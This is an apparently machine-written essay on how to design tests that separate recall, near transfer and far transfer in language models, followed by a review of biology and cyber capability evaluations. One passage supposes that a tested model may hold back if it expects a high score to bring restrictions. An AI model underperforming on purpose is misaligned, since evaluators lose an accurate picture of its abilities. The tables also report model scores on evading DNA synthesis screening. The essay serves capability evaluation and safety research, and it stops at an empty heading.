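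The Riemann hypothesis, which states that all nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2, was proved on November 20, 2026. According to djbinder, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved it while working with the company's internal Claude models. Unlike the researcher who managed the work on HAWK, Alpöge is a specialist in number theory. The proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, but crediting the model with transferring a method would require a record of which of them proposed it.

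## Designing a test that tells the three apart

When a model solves a published problem or an open one, testers have to guess where the solution came from. In an experiment, they can decide beforehand what the model learns and then vary how much help it gets. Gick and Holyoak varied the help by giving only some students a hint. Testers can also vary what a language model learns by fine-tuning copies of it on different texts.

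### Five kinds of training and three kinds of cue

Take the earlier problem of the waterworks that has to fill a tank within the hour by sending a modest flow through all its pipes at once. A tester could fine-tune five copies of a model, each on one of these texts:

- an unrelated problem with its solution, such as how a bakery keeps its flour dry
- the waterworks problem itself, with its solution
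- a reworded version, in which engineers have to fill a reservoir before a festival and open every water main partway
- the fortress story, which has the same structure but comes from another field
- a lookalike, in which a waterworks also has to fill a tank within the hour, but a jammed valve is holding back the water and the solution is to replace it

Each copy then gets the waterworks problem in three separate sessions. One session gives no cue, one adds a general hint that something the model has learned may help, and one prints the copy's own training text above the problem. This makes 15 combinations.

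| Trained on | No cue | General hint | Training text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | Baseline: solving the problem without the case | Effect of the hint itself | Effect of extra text |
| The exact item | Verbatim recall | Recall that needs a reminder | Copying |
| A reworded item | Unprompted near transfer | Near transfer after a reminder | Near mapping |
| A structural match from another field | Unprompted far transfer | Far transfer after a reminder | Far mapping |
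| A surface lookalike | Errors from a false resemblance | Whether a hint adds to them | Whether the model rejects a bad analogy in plain view |

Most cells are informative only when compared with others. If the copy trained on the fortress story solves more problems without a cue than the copy trained on bakeries, the difference is unprompted far transfer. If the hint raises the score further, the added successes are problems where the model could use the story but had not retrieved it unprompted. If printing the story in the prompt raises the score again, the model had not recalled the story well enough even with the hint. Any remaining failures come from mapping or adapting the story, or from some side demand such as counting. If the copy trained on the lookalike scores below the baseline, the resemblance has misled it.

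The exact item needs an extra check, because a model could both remember the answer and understand it. As with the altered riddles, the tester can change the item so that the remembered answer is wrong, for instance by having only one pipe reach the tank, and see whether the model still recommends using all the pipes. Nwadike and colleagues recommend also examining the intermediate steps a model writes down. A mention of the fortress in those steps would be useful evidence, though weaker than a difference between rows.

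### Why the hint needs its own control

A hint can raise a model's score without helping it recall a relevant case, for instance by making it reason for longer. The tester therefore has to give the same hint to a copy of the model that has learned nothing relevant.

Gick and Holyoak gave the hint to ten people who had read only the story about identical twins. One had solved the radiation problem before reading the story, and none of the others solved it after the hint. The hint alone seems to help people little, although ten is a small group.

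Language models may react differently. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 to recall and solve a few example problems before it answered a question from the school mathematics test GSM8K. It got 71.5% right after recalling relevant problems and 75.3% after recalling biology questions, such as how photosynthesis works. One reason may be that relevant problems are harder to invent and solve. In a sample from a more difficult test, GPT-3.5 correctly solved 62% of the relevant examples it invented and 86% of the random mathematics ones. On a set of mostly logical tasks, however, it did slightly better with relevant examples (63.2%) than with biology ones (61.7%).

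GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the study shows that a tester who tried only the instruction to recall relevant problems could attribute a gain to analogy when recalling problems about photosynthesis would also have produced it.

*A³-Bench* (2026) applies the cue side of the design to recent models by supplying scientific concepts and solution patterns suited to each problem. On a set of olympiad and entrance-exam problems, these cues raised the average score of ten models by 11.12 percentage points over no cue, but by only 6.35 points over an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction alone therefore produced more than two fifths of the gain, without any relevant material. The rest cannot be credited entirely to better retrieval, because a solution pattern can give away part of the answer.

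### Rotating the cases

One waterworks problem can't support a general conclusion, and an easy problem in one row would distort the comparison. The test therefore needs many problems, divided into five groups that rotate through the rows. The first copy of the model learns the exact problems in group A, reworded versions of those in group B, structural matches for group C, lookalikes for group D and nothing relevant to group E. With each new copy, every group shifts by one place. After five copies, every problem has appeared once in every row, so an easy problem raises the scores in all the rows equally.

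*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller rotation. A model generated 2,000 problems, 500 for each combination of two topics and two methods. The topics were probability and combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. One method looks for a quantity that stays the same while other things change, and the other counts the same collection in two ways. The researchers fine-tuned five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on one combination at a time, then tested each model on problems that shared either the topic or the method of its training, but not both.

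Training on the same method beat training on the same topic by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The advantage was 14.3 points with 800 new problems, two other topics (number theory and geometry) and two other methods. Surface similarity can't explain this, because problems that shared a topic were more alike on both automatic measures than those that shared a method. A generally better set of examples can't explain it either, because every set served once as same-method training and once as same-topic training.

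This is good evidence that small models can apply a method from one topic to another, but weaker evidence of far transfer. The topics are all mathematical, and several hundred worked solutions teach a method much more thoroughly than one story about a general. In the second experiment, the advantage was 15 to 36 points for the pigeonhole method (with more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole) but only 1 to 10 points for the other. The answer to a pigeonhole problem is often the smallest number that guarantees a match, so the models may partly have learned a typical form of answer.

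The baseline should come from a copy of the model trained on unrelated problems, because using an untrained model would make every kind of training look more useful than it is. In the study's first experiment, Llama-3-8B solved fewer than 3% of the problems in every group before training. Training on the same topic with the wrong method raised its scores by 1 to 6 points, and some of that gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer.

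Rotation works only if the groups are independent. Training on half of a set of murder mysteries improved Olmo 3's accuracy on the other half, so if two groups share a solution pattern, training on one would contaminate the other. *Hubble* (2025) trained a set of open models on data with test items inserted a set number of times. One of its test sets consisted of near-identical examples that shared a first sentence. The researchers had put some of these examples in the group that the models never saw and related ones in the group that the models saw 16 times, which made the test set useless for one of their analyses. Related items should therefore go into the same group.

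### The retrieval share

A single number can express how much of what a solver can do with a case appears without a reminder:

retrieval share = (solved unprompted − baseline) / (solved with hint − baseline)

A share of 1 means the hint adds nothing, because the solver already retrieves every case it can use. A share of 0 means having learned the case doesn't help until the solver gets the hint.

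In Gick and Holyoak's experiment with three stories, 20% of students solved the radiation problem unprompted and 92% solved it with the hint. In an earlier experiment, 8% solved it without any story. The share is

(20 − 8) / (92 − 8) = 12 / 84 ≈ 0.14

Only about a seventh of the benefit that the story could provide appeared without the hint.

The figure is very uncertain. The 20% is 3 of 15 students, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 45%. Even if the other two percentages were exact, the share could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.44. The baseline also comes from 50 students who worked in their psychology classes, whereas the students with the three stories were paid volunteers. Two of the three unprompted solutions were only partial, while all the solutions in the other two groups were complete. If only complete solutions count, the unprompted rate falls to 7%, which is below the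 baseline, and the share is about zero.

The share also depends on what else the solver has learned. When students had read only the fortress story, 41% solved the problem before the hint and 76% had solved it after the hint. With the same baseline, the share is (41 − 8) / (76 − 8), or about 0.49. The difference in unprompted success between the two experiments was not statistically significant, but competing stories would probably make retrieval harder. A tester who compares two models should therefore give both the same number of cases to learn.

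If the hint also changes the score of a copy of the model that hasn't learned the base cases, the denominator should use that copy's score with the hint as its baseline. Suppose a model solves 10% of problems with no relevant training, 20% after learning the base cases and 50% when it also gets a hint. The share appears to be 10 / 40 = 0.25. But if the hint alone raises the score of the copy without base cases from 10% to 30%, the base cases add only 20 points when both copies get the hint. The corrected share is 10 / 20 = 0.5, so the model retrieves twice as well as the first calculation suggested.

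Puranam and colleagues tested each of their two stories with each of two business problems, but they had no group without stories, so the retrieval share cannot be calculated from their results. On the problem about the training program, GPT-4 succeeded in 14 of 15 runs without the hint and all 15 with it. These scores do not establish that retrieval was nearly perfect. If GPT-4 would also have succeeded in 14 of 15 runs without reading the stories, the retrieval share would be zero. It would also be too unstable to use, because only one run would separate the baseline from a perfect score.

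### Two models with the same average

The following scores are fictional. Both models took a test with equal numbers of recall, near and far items.

| | Recall | Near | Far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 15% | 60% |
| Model B | 62% | 60% | 58% | 60% |

The models would tie on a leaderboard but perform very differently on a real job. If 80% of the job's problems are like the recall items and the rest are split equally between near and far, Model A solves 84.5% and Model B 61.4%. If 80% are like the far items, with the rest again split equally, Model A solves 28.5% and Model B 58.6%.

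Even these separate scores do not show that Model B is good at far transfer. If it solves 55% of the far items without relevant training, its base cases add only three points, and it is mostly working the problems out from scratch. That may be just as useful to a user, but it is a different ability, and the model's success on new problems would depend on how hard they are rather than on which cases it has learned.

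### Controlling what the model has seen

The cleanest way to control exposure is to take a model whose training data is public and fine-tune it on newly invented cases. Before doing so, the tester can search the data for similar cases and drop any problem with a close match. Fictional names alone don't make a case new, because a story about the planet Zorb in which a queen divides her fleet among several wormholes has the same underlying plot as the fortress story.

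Testers can also fine-tune models whose earlier training they can't inspect. *Memory Dial* (2026), which trains versions of a model to memorize to different degrees, points out that any earlier exposure is the same for every version, so it can't by itself explain a difference between them. Spiesberger and colleagues relied on the same argument when they trained Qwen models. But if the original model already solves 95% of the problems, no kind of training has much room to help. Fine-tuning might also revive a solution that the model had partly learned before.

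The number of repetitions must be the same in every row. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Magar and Schwartz that distinguished storing leaked test answers from using them to score better. Larger models used the answers more, and so did models that had seen them more often. A tester should therefore check separately that each copy has stored its cases, for example by asking it to retell them, as Gick and Holyoak asked their students to do. Without this check, the tester can't tell a failure to use a case from a failure to learn it. The training text should also state each case in several ways, to help the model use it in either direction.

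A tester who cannot fine-tune the model can instead write problems after its training cutoff. This rules out verbatim recall, but the training data may still contain a near case. It also fills only the top row of the design, because the tester has no copy of the model that learned the exact item. The tester can still measure mapping, though not retrieval from training, by putting a new base case in the prompt and comparing the result with those from prompts that have no cue or an unrelated case.

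Developers could fill in the missing rows by inserting base cases from distant fields into the training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) proposes the same method for test items and argues that the items must be chosen at random, which makes the items left out a fair comparison group. According to the paper, the developers of the open model Apertus have already inserted marker texts to study memorization, and Bordt and Pawelczyk (2026) found that such insertions need not meaningfully harm a model.

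### Writing and rating the items

Writing the solution before the question makes it easier to write a correct test item. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), one language model builds a chain of steps from textbook material and then writes a question that requires that chain. Another model checks the steps. Experts found errors in 3% of a random sample of machine-learning questions and in none of the sampled finance questions. They also reviewed questions that the strongest models had answered incorrectly, because a wrong answer key is most likely to show up there.

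The writer of a transfer test can start from a chain of causes, such as "full force along one path destroys something valuable, so divide the force and bring it together at the goal". The writer then sets this chain in two different fields to get the base case and the target problem. To make the lookalike, the writer keeps the target problem's setting but changes one of the causes.

People who don't know the purpose of each pair should then rate its surface similarity and structural similarity separately. They should compare the goal, the obstacle and the solution one by one, because asking only which solutions a story suggests can miss differences that affect transfer. Gick and Holyoak wrote another story about the general, in which he has to stage a parade that the whole country can see. He again sends small groups down many roads, but there is no enemy and there are no mines. Two groups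 of 17 students rated how strongly the attack and the parade suggested various solutions to the radiation problem, and their ratings did not differ significantly. Yet when other students used the stories as a hint, 76% found the convergence solution after reading about the attack and only 49% after reading about the parade. The raters had not been asked whether each story's goal and obstacles matched the doctor's.

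The rating procedure could follow the one in *IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), which presents 144 pairs of problems that come from different sciences but require the same sequence of steps. Three language models scored each candidate pair from 1 to 5 on whether the two problems had equivalent logic, required separate knowledge, were equally difficult and were each self-contained. A pair passed only if every score was at least 3.5, and about half of the 429 candidates did. Two human experts who rated 50 candidates agreed exactly on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.714, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

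The pairs themselves would not work as structural matches in the crossed design. In one pair, the solver calculates the pressure of a gas and then the acidity of a solution. Both problems involve recalling a formula and putting numbers into it, but knowing how to solve the gas problem doesn't help someone who has forgotten the acidity formula. The acidity problem also needs a square root and a logarithm, so the two are probably not equally hard.

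*IsoSci* also shows why every item needs a baseline. Models improved on 69 pairs when they used reasoning, and in 63 of those they improved on only one of the two problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that these gains depended on knowledge, but their count includes pairs in which the model had already solved the other problem without reasoning, so it could not have improved on both.

The best measure of difficulty is how often solvers succeed without a relevant case. A tester can run every problem on the copy trained on unrelated material and match the groups by success rate. Problems that almost every copy solves leave no room for transfer, while problems that nobody solves may have answers that do not follow from the facts. A baseline of roughly 10% to 30% is reasonable. Goudarzi and colleagues kept problems that their generating model solved by the intended method without being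 told which method to use. That filter would not suit a test of retrieval in strong models, because a strong model probably needs no base case for those problems.

### How many items

Suppose one kind of training leads to 50% correct answers and another to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

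items in each arm, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Here n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 385. Detecting a difference of five points, between 50% and 55%, takes about 1,560.

With the rotation, 385 problems are enough for the whole design, because each one appears in every row. The tester divides them into five groups of 77, and the five copies together give 5,775 answers under the three cues. Comparing the same problems across rows usually reduces the number needed somewhat. Writing is the larger burden, because each problem also needs a reworded version, a structural match and a lookalike, for a total of 1,540 texts. The experts who checked the textbook questions spent about 24 minutes on each, so checking every text at that rate would take more than 600 hours. Checking a random tenth, as they did, would take about 62 hours.

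The calculation assumes that the problems are independent. If they come in groups of five that share a solution plan, a model that knows the plan will tend to solve all five. With a correlation of 0.2 between results within a group, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 690. Running one problem many times does not reduce the number of problems needed. The 15 runs for each condition in the study by Puranam and colleagues measure how reliably GPT-4 solved that problem, but provide hardly any evidence of how it would do on others.

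Estimating a retrieval share takes more problems than a simple comparison because the share combines three uncertain percentages. The tester should report a confidence interval, which can be calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples of the problems and working out the share for each sample. If the score with the hint is not clearly above the baseline, the tester should report the separate scores without the share.

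### Where such tests can fail

The full design requires control over training, and the most capable commercial models usually have closed training data. Outside testers can measure what these models do with a case in the prompt. They can measure retrieval from training only if the developer inserts cases into the training data or lets them fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on a few hundred cases may not leave the same kind of memory as training on them among trillions of other words.

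A model may also recognize that it is being tested and try harder than usual, or hold back if it expects a high score to lead to restrictions. If this happens equally in every row, the differences between rows remain meaningful even though the scores do not. Hints are more of a problem because they make a test more obvious. Puranam and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 cited both stories after the hint because of a demand effect, in which a model adjusts its answer to what researchers seem to want. Presenting the problems as ordinary user requests reduces this risk, and giving the hint without a base case shows how much remains.

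Tools change what counts as retrieval. Petersen and colleagues note that a model can draw cases from its training data and sometimes from a knowledge base it can query. A model with web access could find the fortress story by searching for ways to divide a force. That would test its choice of search terms more than its memory. It could also find the test if the tester has published the items. To separate the three routes, the tester should turn web search off and keep the items offline. To learn what users could achieve, the tester should run the problems again with search on and record every query.

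Finally, the models that researchers can control most fully tend to be small, and large models may behave differently. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) had models score 20 candidate stories by how closely each paralleled a given story. Some candidates resembled the given story only in surface details, while others were true parallels with different details. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters scored about 0.35, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82. The Llama models ranked a true parallel above a false one in 45% to 49% of cases, no better than guessing, while the larger models did so in 89%.

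Testing only the Llama models would have suggested that language models can't recognize such parallels. An eightfold increase in size didn't improve their performance, so extrapolating from them would not have predicted the large models' success either. A low far-transfer score from a small open model is therefore poor evidence that a leading commercial model lacks the ability.

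## What tests of biological and cyber capability measure

Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities with exams, agent tasks and trials in which people work with a model. Unlike the crossed design, these tests rarely control what a model learned in training or vary the help it gets. Some related experiments come close to that design, for instance by removing hazardous documents from the training data, and help show which kind of transfer a good score reflects.

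### Exams on hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is a public multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its questions cover facts that are harmless in themselves but related to hazardous work. Developers often use the biology part to check whether a safeguard has removed dangerous knowledge from a model.

A model can answer such a question by verbatim recall, since the exam is public, or by near transfer from a paper that states the fact in other words. Far transfer is unlikely to help much, because an analogy with another field doesn't supply an established fact about biology.

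A model can also guess well without knowing the fact. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always picking the longest of the four options gives 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate g. Then

score = k + (1 − k) × g, so k = (score − g) / (1 − g)

A model that scores 50% knows a third of the answers if it guesses at random on the rest. If it guesses by answer length instead, it knows only 0.04 / 0.54, or about 7%. This score is realistic, because O'Brien and colleagues trained their comparison model only until it reached 50%.

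They therefore used two stricter versions of the exam. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. The other has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the list of options, instead measuring the probability it assigns to each answer separately. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) illustrates how a list of options can help: naming the capital of Laos takes more knowledge than picking it from London, Paris, Rome and Vientiane.

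Models trained on DNA instead of text can benefit from a similar shortcut. In many tests, they have to identify the type of a DNA sequence, such as whether it is a promoter, a region where a cell starts reading a gene. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (2026) compares five such models with a simple baseline on 57 datasets. The baseline counts how often each run of six letters occurs in a sequence, but ignores where. DNA has four letters, so this gives 4⁶ = 4,096 counts.

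If one type of DNA sequence contains more of the letters C and G than the other, a baseline that only counts letters can tell them apart. If a model only matches that baseline, its score is not evidence that it learned anything about how the DNA works. The datasets concern ordinary biology, but the same warning applies to any test of hazardous sequences in which the two classes differ in their letter counts.

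### Models trained without the documents

O'Brien and colleagues came close to removing the base cases in another experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without texts about dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful uses). The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage and restored those classified as harmless.

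On the version of the exam without visible options, the filtered models did no better than guessing, while their general abilities hardly changed. They evidently could not work out the missing facts from the rest of their training data. This is good evidence that the exam measures stored knowledge in models of this size, though a much larger model might infer more from the same data. The result doesn't separate verbatim recall from near transfer, because the filter removed both the texts that state a fact and most of the closely related texts.

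The researchers then tested what the models could do with information in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

These two conditions are two cells of the crossed design, in which a model has no relevant training and gets either no cue or the text itself. The abstract contains the answer, so the model only has to find it. The result shows that a filtered model can still read about hazardous biology. To test whether it can also map a known case onto a new one, the prompt would have to contain a related case with a different answer.

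A web search could therefore give a model some of the information the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often do without the model. That is true when the person can look up the answer, but a model that can adapt what it finds might still help.

Another safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Unlike filtering, it kept models from using the abstracts in their prompts. But no combination of defenses worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model on hazardous texts and put the abstract in its prompt.

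Filtering worked better against fine-tuning alone. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports a weaker result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 of these viruses and gave it a modest ability to predict properties of one of them. The two experiments used different kinds of models and tests, so they don't contradict each other, but filtering doesn't guarantee that a model can't gain the capability later.

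O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of the hazardous texts, expecting their scores on the exam to fall, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False statements can't teach a model true facts, so the researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with the vocabulary of biology and better at guessing. Scores on even the stricter versions of the exam may therefore reflect something other than knowledge.

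### Practical troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test contains questions about what went wrong in a laboratory experiment or how to fix it, some of which include images. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists.

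Verbatim recall is less likely on this test than on WMDP because the questions are not public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) lists the test among its private evaluations. But laboratories often run into the same kinds of problems, and researchers describe many of them in papers, manuals and forums. A model can adapt the remedy for a similar problem in its training data, so a good score is mainly evidence of near transfer.

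A model could outscore virologists even if it is worse than they are at transfer, because it may have more cases to draw on. A virologist has the experience of one career, while the model may have read about thousands of failed experiments. If the model adapts each case less well, that would matter much more to someone with a new problem than to someone with a common one.

The test also gives the model a clear question and the facts it needs. In the laboratory, somebody has to notice the problem and decide which facts matter. Batalis makes a similar point about tests in which a model looks for errors planted in published protocols. Finding these errors is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose experiment has failed.

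#### When a one-sentence hint is enough

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested agents on 20 decisions from the unpublished records of real laboratories, mostly in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent received the records that existed at the time of the decision and had to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the scoring criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Across five agents, the pass rate was 47% on criteria that required identifying something, but 21% on those that required a choice or a ranking.

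The researchers then picked five central decisions that every agent had got wrong. For each one, they gave Astra an extra sentence pointing to evidence it already had. Astra got all five decisions right, and its average score on these tasks rose from about 33% to 64%.

This resembles the effect of Gick and Holyoak's hint and suggests that Astra had the knowledge but did not use it unprompted. But these hints were more specific than Gick and Holyoak's. One told the agent to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, which is most of the reasoning behind the correct choice. The researchers had also picked only failures, so the success rate without hints was zero from the start. They ran each task once with the hint, and some of the decisions might have changed on a second attempt without one. Reilly and colleagues work for a company that sells this kind of test,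 so an independent repetition would be useful.

Still, a test without hints would have underestimated what Astra could do for a user who knew enough to supply the hint, which would be easy for an expert but probably too hard for a novice.

### Agents with tools

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents with software tools can do work that a biologist might do at a computer. In one task, the agent designs DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence. In another, it writes code for a laboratory robot to join fragments. In the third, it tries to get a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The table gives the average scores of six of the eight models and of the human experts.

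| | Fragment design | Robot control | Evading screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 100% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% (refused at least half) | 90% | Refused |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 73% | Refused |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 51% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5 | 76% | 57% | 57% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 73% | 44% |
| Human experts | 33% | 20% | 22% |

Biologists have published detailed instructions for the first two tasks but not for evading screening. Liu and colleagues conclude that models apply established methods as well as experts do but are weaker at making conceptual leaps. On this view, the models are good at near transfer and worse when a task is less like any known case.

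The scores fit that view but are weak evidence for it. Only four of the models in the table attempted all three tasks, and they averaged 85% on fragment design, 70% on robot control and 55% on evading screening. Qwen3.5 scored the same on robot control and evading screening. Only one task has no published method, so we can't tell whether the missing method or something else made it harder. The experts' scores help a little. Experts did about equally well on robot control and evading screening, so the screening task was not unusually difficult for people.

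A good score on that task would not count as far transfer either. The agent has to combine ideas in a new way, but they all come from bioinformatics, the field of the problem.

The gap between models and experts is probably smaller than it looks. The experts had at most five hours per task and had to write code to solve it, although biologists would normally design fragments with dedicated software. Some experts lost points because of programming mistakes.

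Liu and colleagues also checked whether success in computer-based tests carries over to a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high used the manufacturer's instructions and photographs of the equipment to write code for a robot. A person ran the code and passed any error messages back to the model. In all three attempts, the robot assembled the DNA correctly. Adapting a published procedure to a particular machine is near transfer, which was enough for this task.

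### Novices with and without a model

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the other means available. Early studies found little uplift. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study in which 100 participants did slightly but not significantly better with GPT-4 than with the internet alone.

Models now help novices substantially on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biosecurity problems. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that had an expert baseline, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

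The models often did better on their own than novices did using them. A participant could therefore have scored well by passing on the model's answer, so the uncertainty about how the model reached that answer also applies to the study's results. The study shows that novices can get useful answers from a model, though not the best ones.

#### The Active Site trial

Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the research organization Active Site with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks modeled on the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety classifiers.

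Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). Growing cells had the highest success rate of the core tasks, at 68.8% with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When all five tasks were analysed together, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models as without, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

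Too few people finished the core tasks for the trial to rule out a substantial effect on them. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

One explanation for the weak effect is that text can't replace hands-on skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had also given a lot of bad advice on a step that people can do entirely at a computer, choosing which DNA fragments to join and by which method.

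The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group who had requested the right fragments. Many of them had also requested wrong ones and, according to their notebooks, often used those. Only 29 had the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who started the task, 12 completed it, so the success rate in the hands-on part was as high as 12 / 29, or 41%, instead of 12 / 56, or 21%. The rate might be lower for the people who chose the wrong fragments or method, since they may have been less careful in the laboratory too.

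Choosing the fragments means applying a standard method to unfamiliar sequences, so the models' mistakes at this step were failures of near transfer. Poor manual skill does not explain them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience offers little protection against misuse, because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without a model learned to keep cells alive, far more than the researchers had expected. But very few people in either group completed the whole sequence, so basic skills at each step were rarely enough for success.

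METR notes that AI companies released four new frontier models while the trial was running. A trial of this kind will nearly always describe outdated models. It also covers only one kind of user. An expert is more likely to recognize bad advice and to give a model the hint it needs, but METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder to run.

### Known flaws, variants and new kinds of flaw

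In computer security, recall, near transfer and far transfer correspond to different kinds of discovery. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use. Software companies publish many flaws when they fix them, so a model has plenty of base cases to draw on.

| What the model does | Closest base case | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces a published flaw | The same flaw in the same program | Verbatim recall, or near transfer if the details have changed |
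| Finds a variant | A similar flaw, often in the same program | Near transfer |
| Finds a new class of flaw | None of the same kind | Far transfer, or a solution worked out without a base case |

Variant analysis is the search for flaws that resemble a known one. A programmer who forgot a safety check in one place may have forgotten it elsewhere, and a fix may repair only the reported one. The code in the two places can have different names and purposes, but the flaw has the same cause. The searcher has to recognize that cause and then check that nothing else in the program prevents the harm.

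The best-known example is Big Sleep, an agent that Google's Project Zero and DeepMind teams built. In 2024 the teams gave it descriptions of recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had not fixed. It found a previously unknown flaw, which SQLite's developers repaired before it reached an official release. In 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, this time with clues from the company's threat-intelligence staff.

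A model that finds an unknown flaw cannot have recalled that flaw verbatim. But in 2024 the teams supplied the base case, so the result shows that the model could map a base case onto a new problem, not that it could retrieve one itself. To measure both, a tester could take a program with a known variant of an earlier flaw and apply the three cues of the crossed design, using the earlier fix as the base case. If the model finds the variant only when shown the fix, a user would have to know which fix to show it.

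#### Results on standard security tests

Meta's report, dated May 2026, covers its Code World Model and three other open-weight models, all from 2025. The four models correctly answered between 61% and 71% of the WMDP questions on computer security. They also attempted the 40 problems in Cybench, which come from past hacking competitions and require the model to find and use a flaw. Meta counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

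| Model | WMDP, computer security | Cybench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.5% | 7 of 40 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 69.0% | 10 of 40 |
| Code World Model | 63.6% | 10 of 40 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.4% | 11 of 40 |

The model with the highest exam score solved the fewest problems, and the lowest-scoring model solved the most. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the results are a reason not to treat exam scores as a measure of practical ability.

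As with open problems, repeated attempts make a low success rate look better. A 3% chance on each of ten independent attempts gives about a 26% chance of at least one success. Counting any success as a pass is sensible if the attacker can keep trying, but it is a poor measure of how reliably the model adapts what it knows. Competition problems are also public, and players often publish their solutions, so some successes may come from recall.

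Meta's private problems are harder to solve by recall. The testers wrote 12 templates and can change how each program arranges its memory, much as GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in a school math problem. The models solved only one or two easy problems out of the 12. Meta attributes the failures partly to the models guessing too much, struggling with long sequences of steps and being unable to go beyond widely documented techniques.

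In another test, the models attacked ten practice computers. Meta told them which types of flaw were present and, whenever they failed at a step, gave them the correct result and let them continue. They completed 41% to 54% of the steps on average but did not take over any of the computers. Since the models had been told the types of flaw, their trouble was in applying a known technique to the system in front of them, not in thinking of the right kind of flaw.

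These results come from four open models with basic tools. Stronger models can do much more, as Claude Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK shows. That attack was near transfer, so it belongs with the variants. No model discovered a new class of flaw in either Meta's tests or the HAWK attack.

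## Which kind of transfer danger thresholds depend on

Developers compare test results like these with capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a harm and the people who might cause it, and several distinguish known threats from new ones. A model that can only recall and adapt published methods might therefore be close to one threshold and far from another.

### Known and new threats

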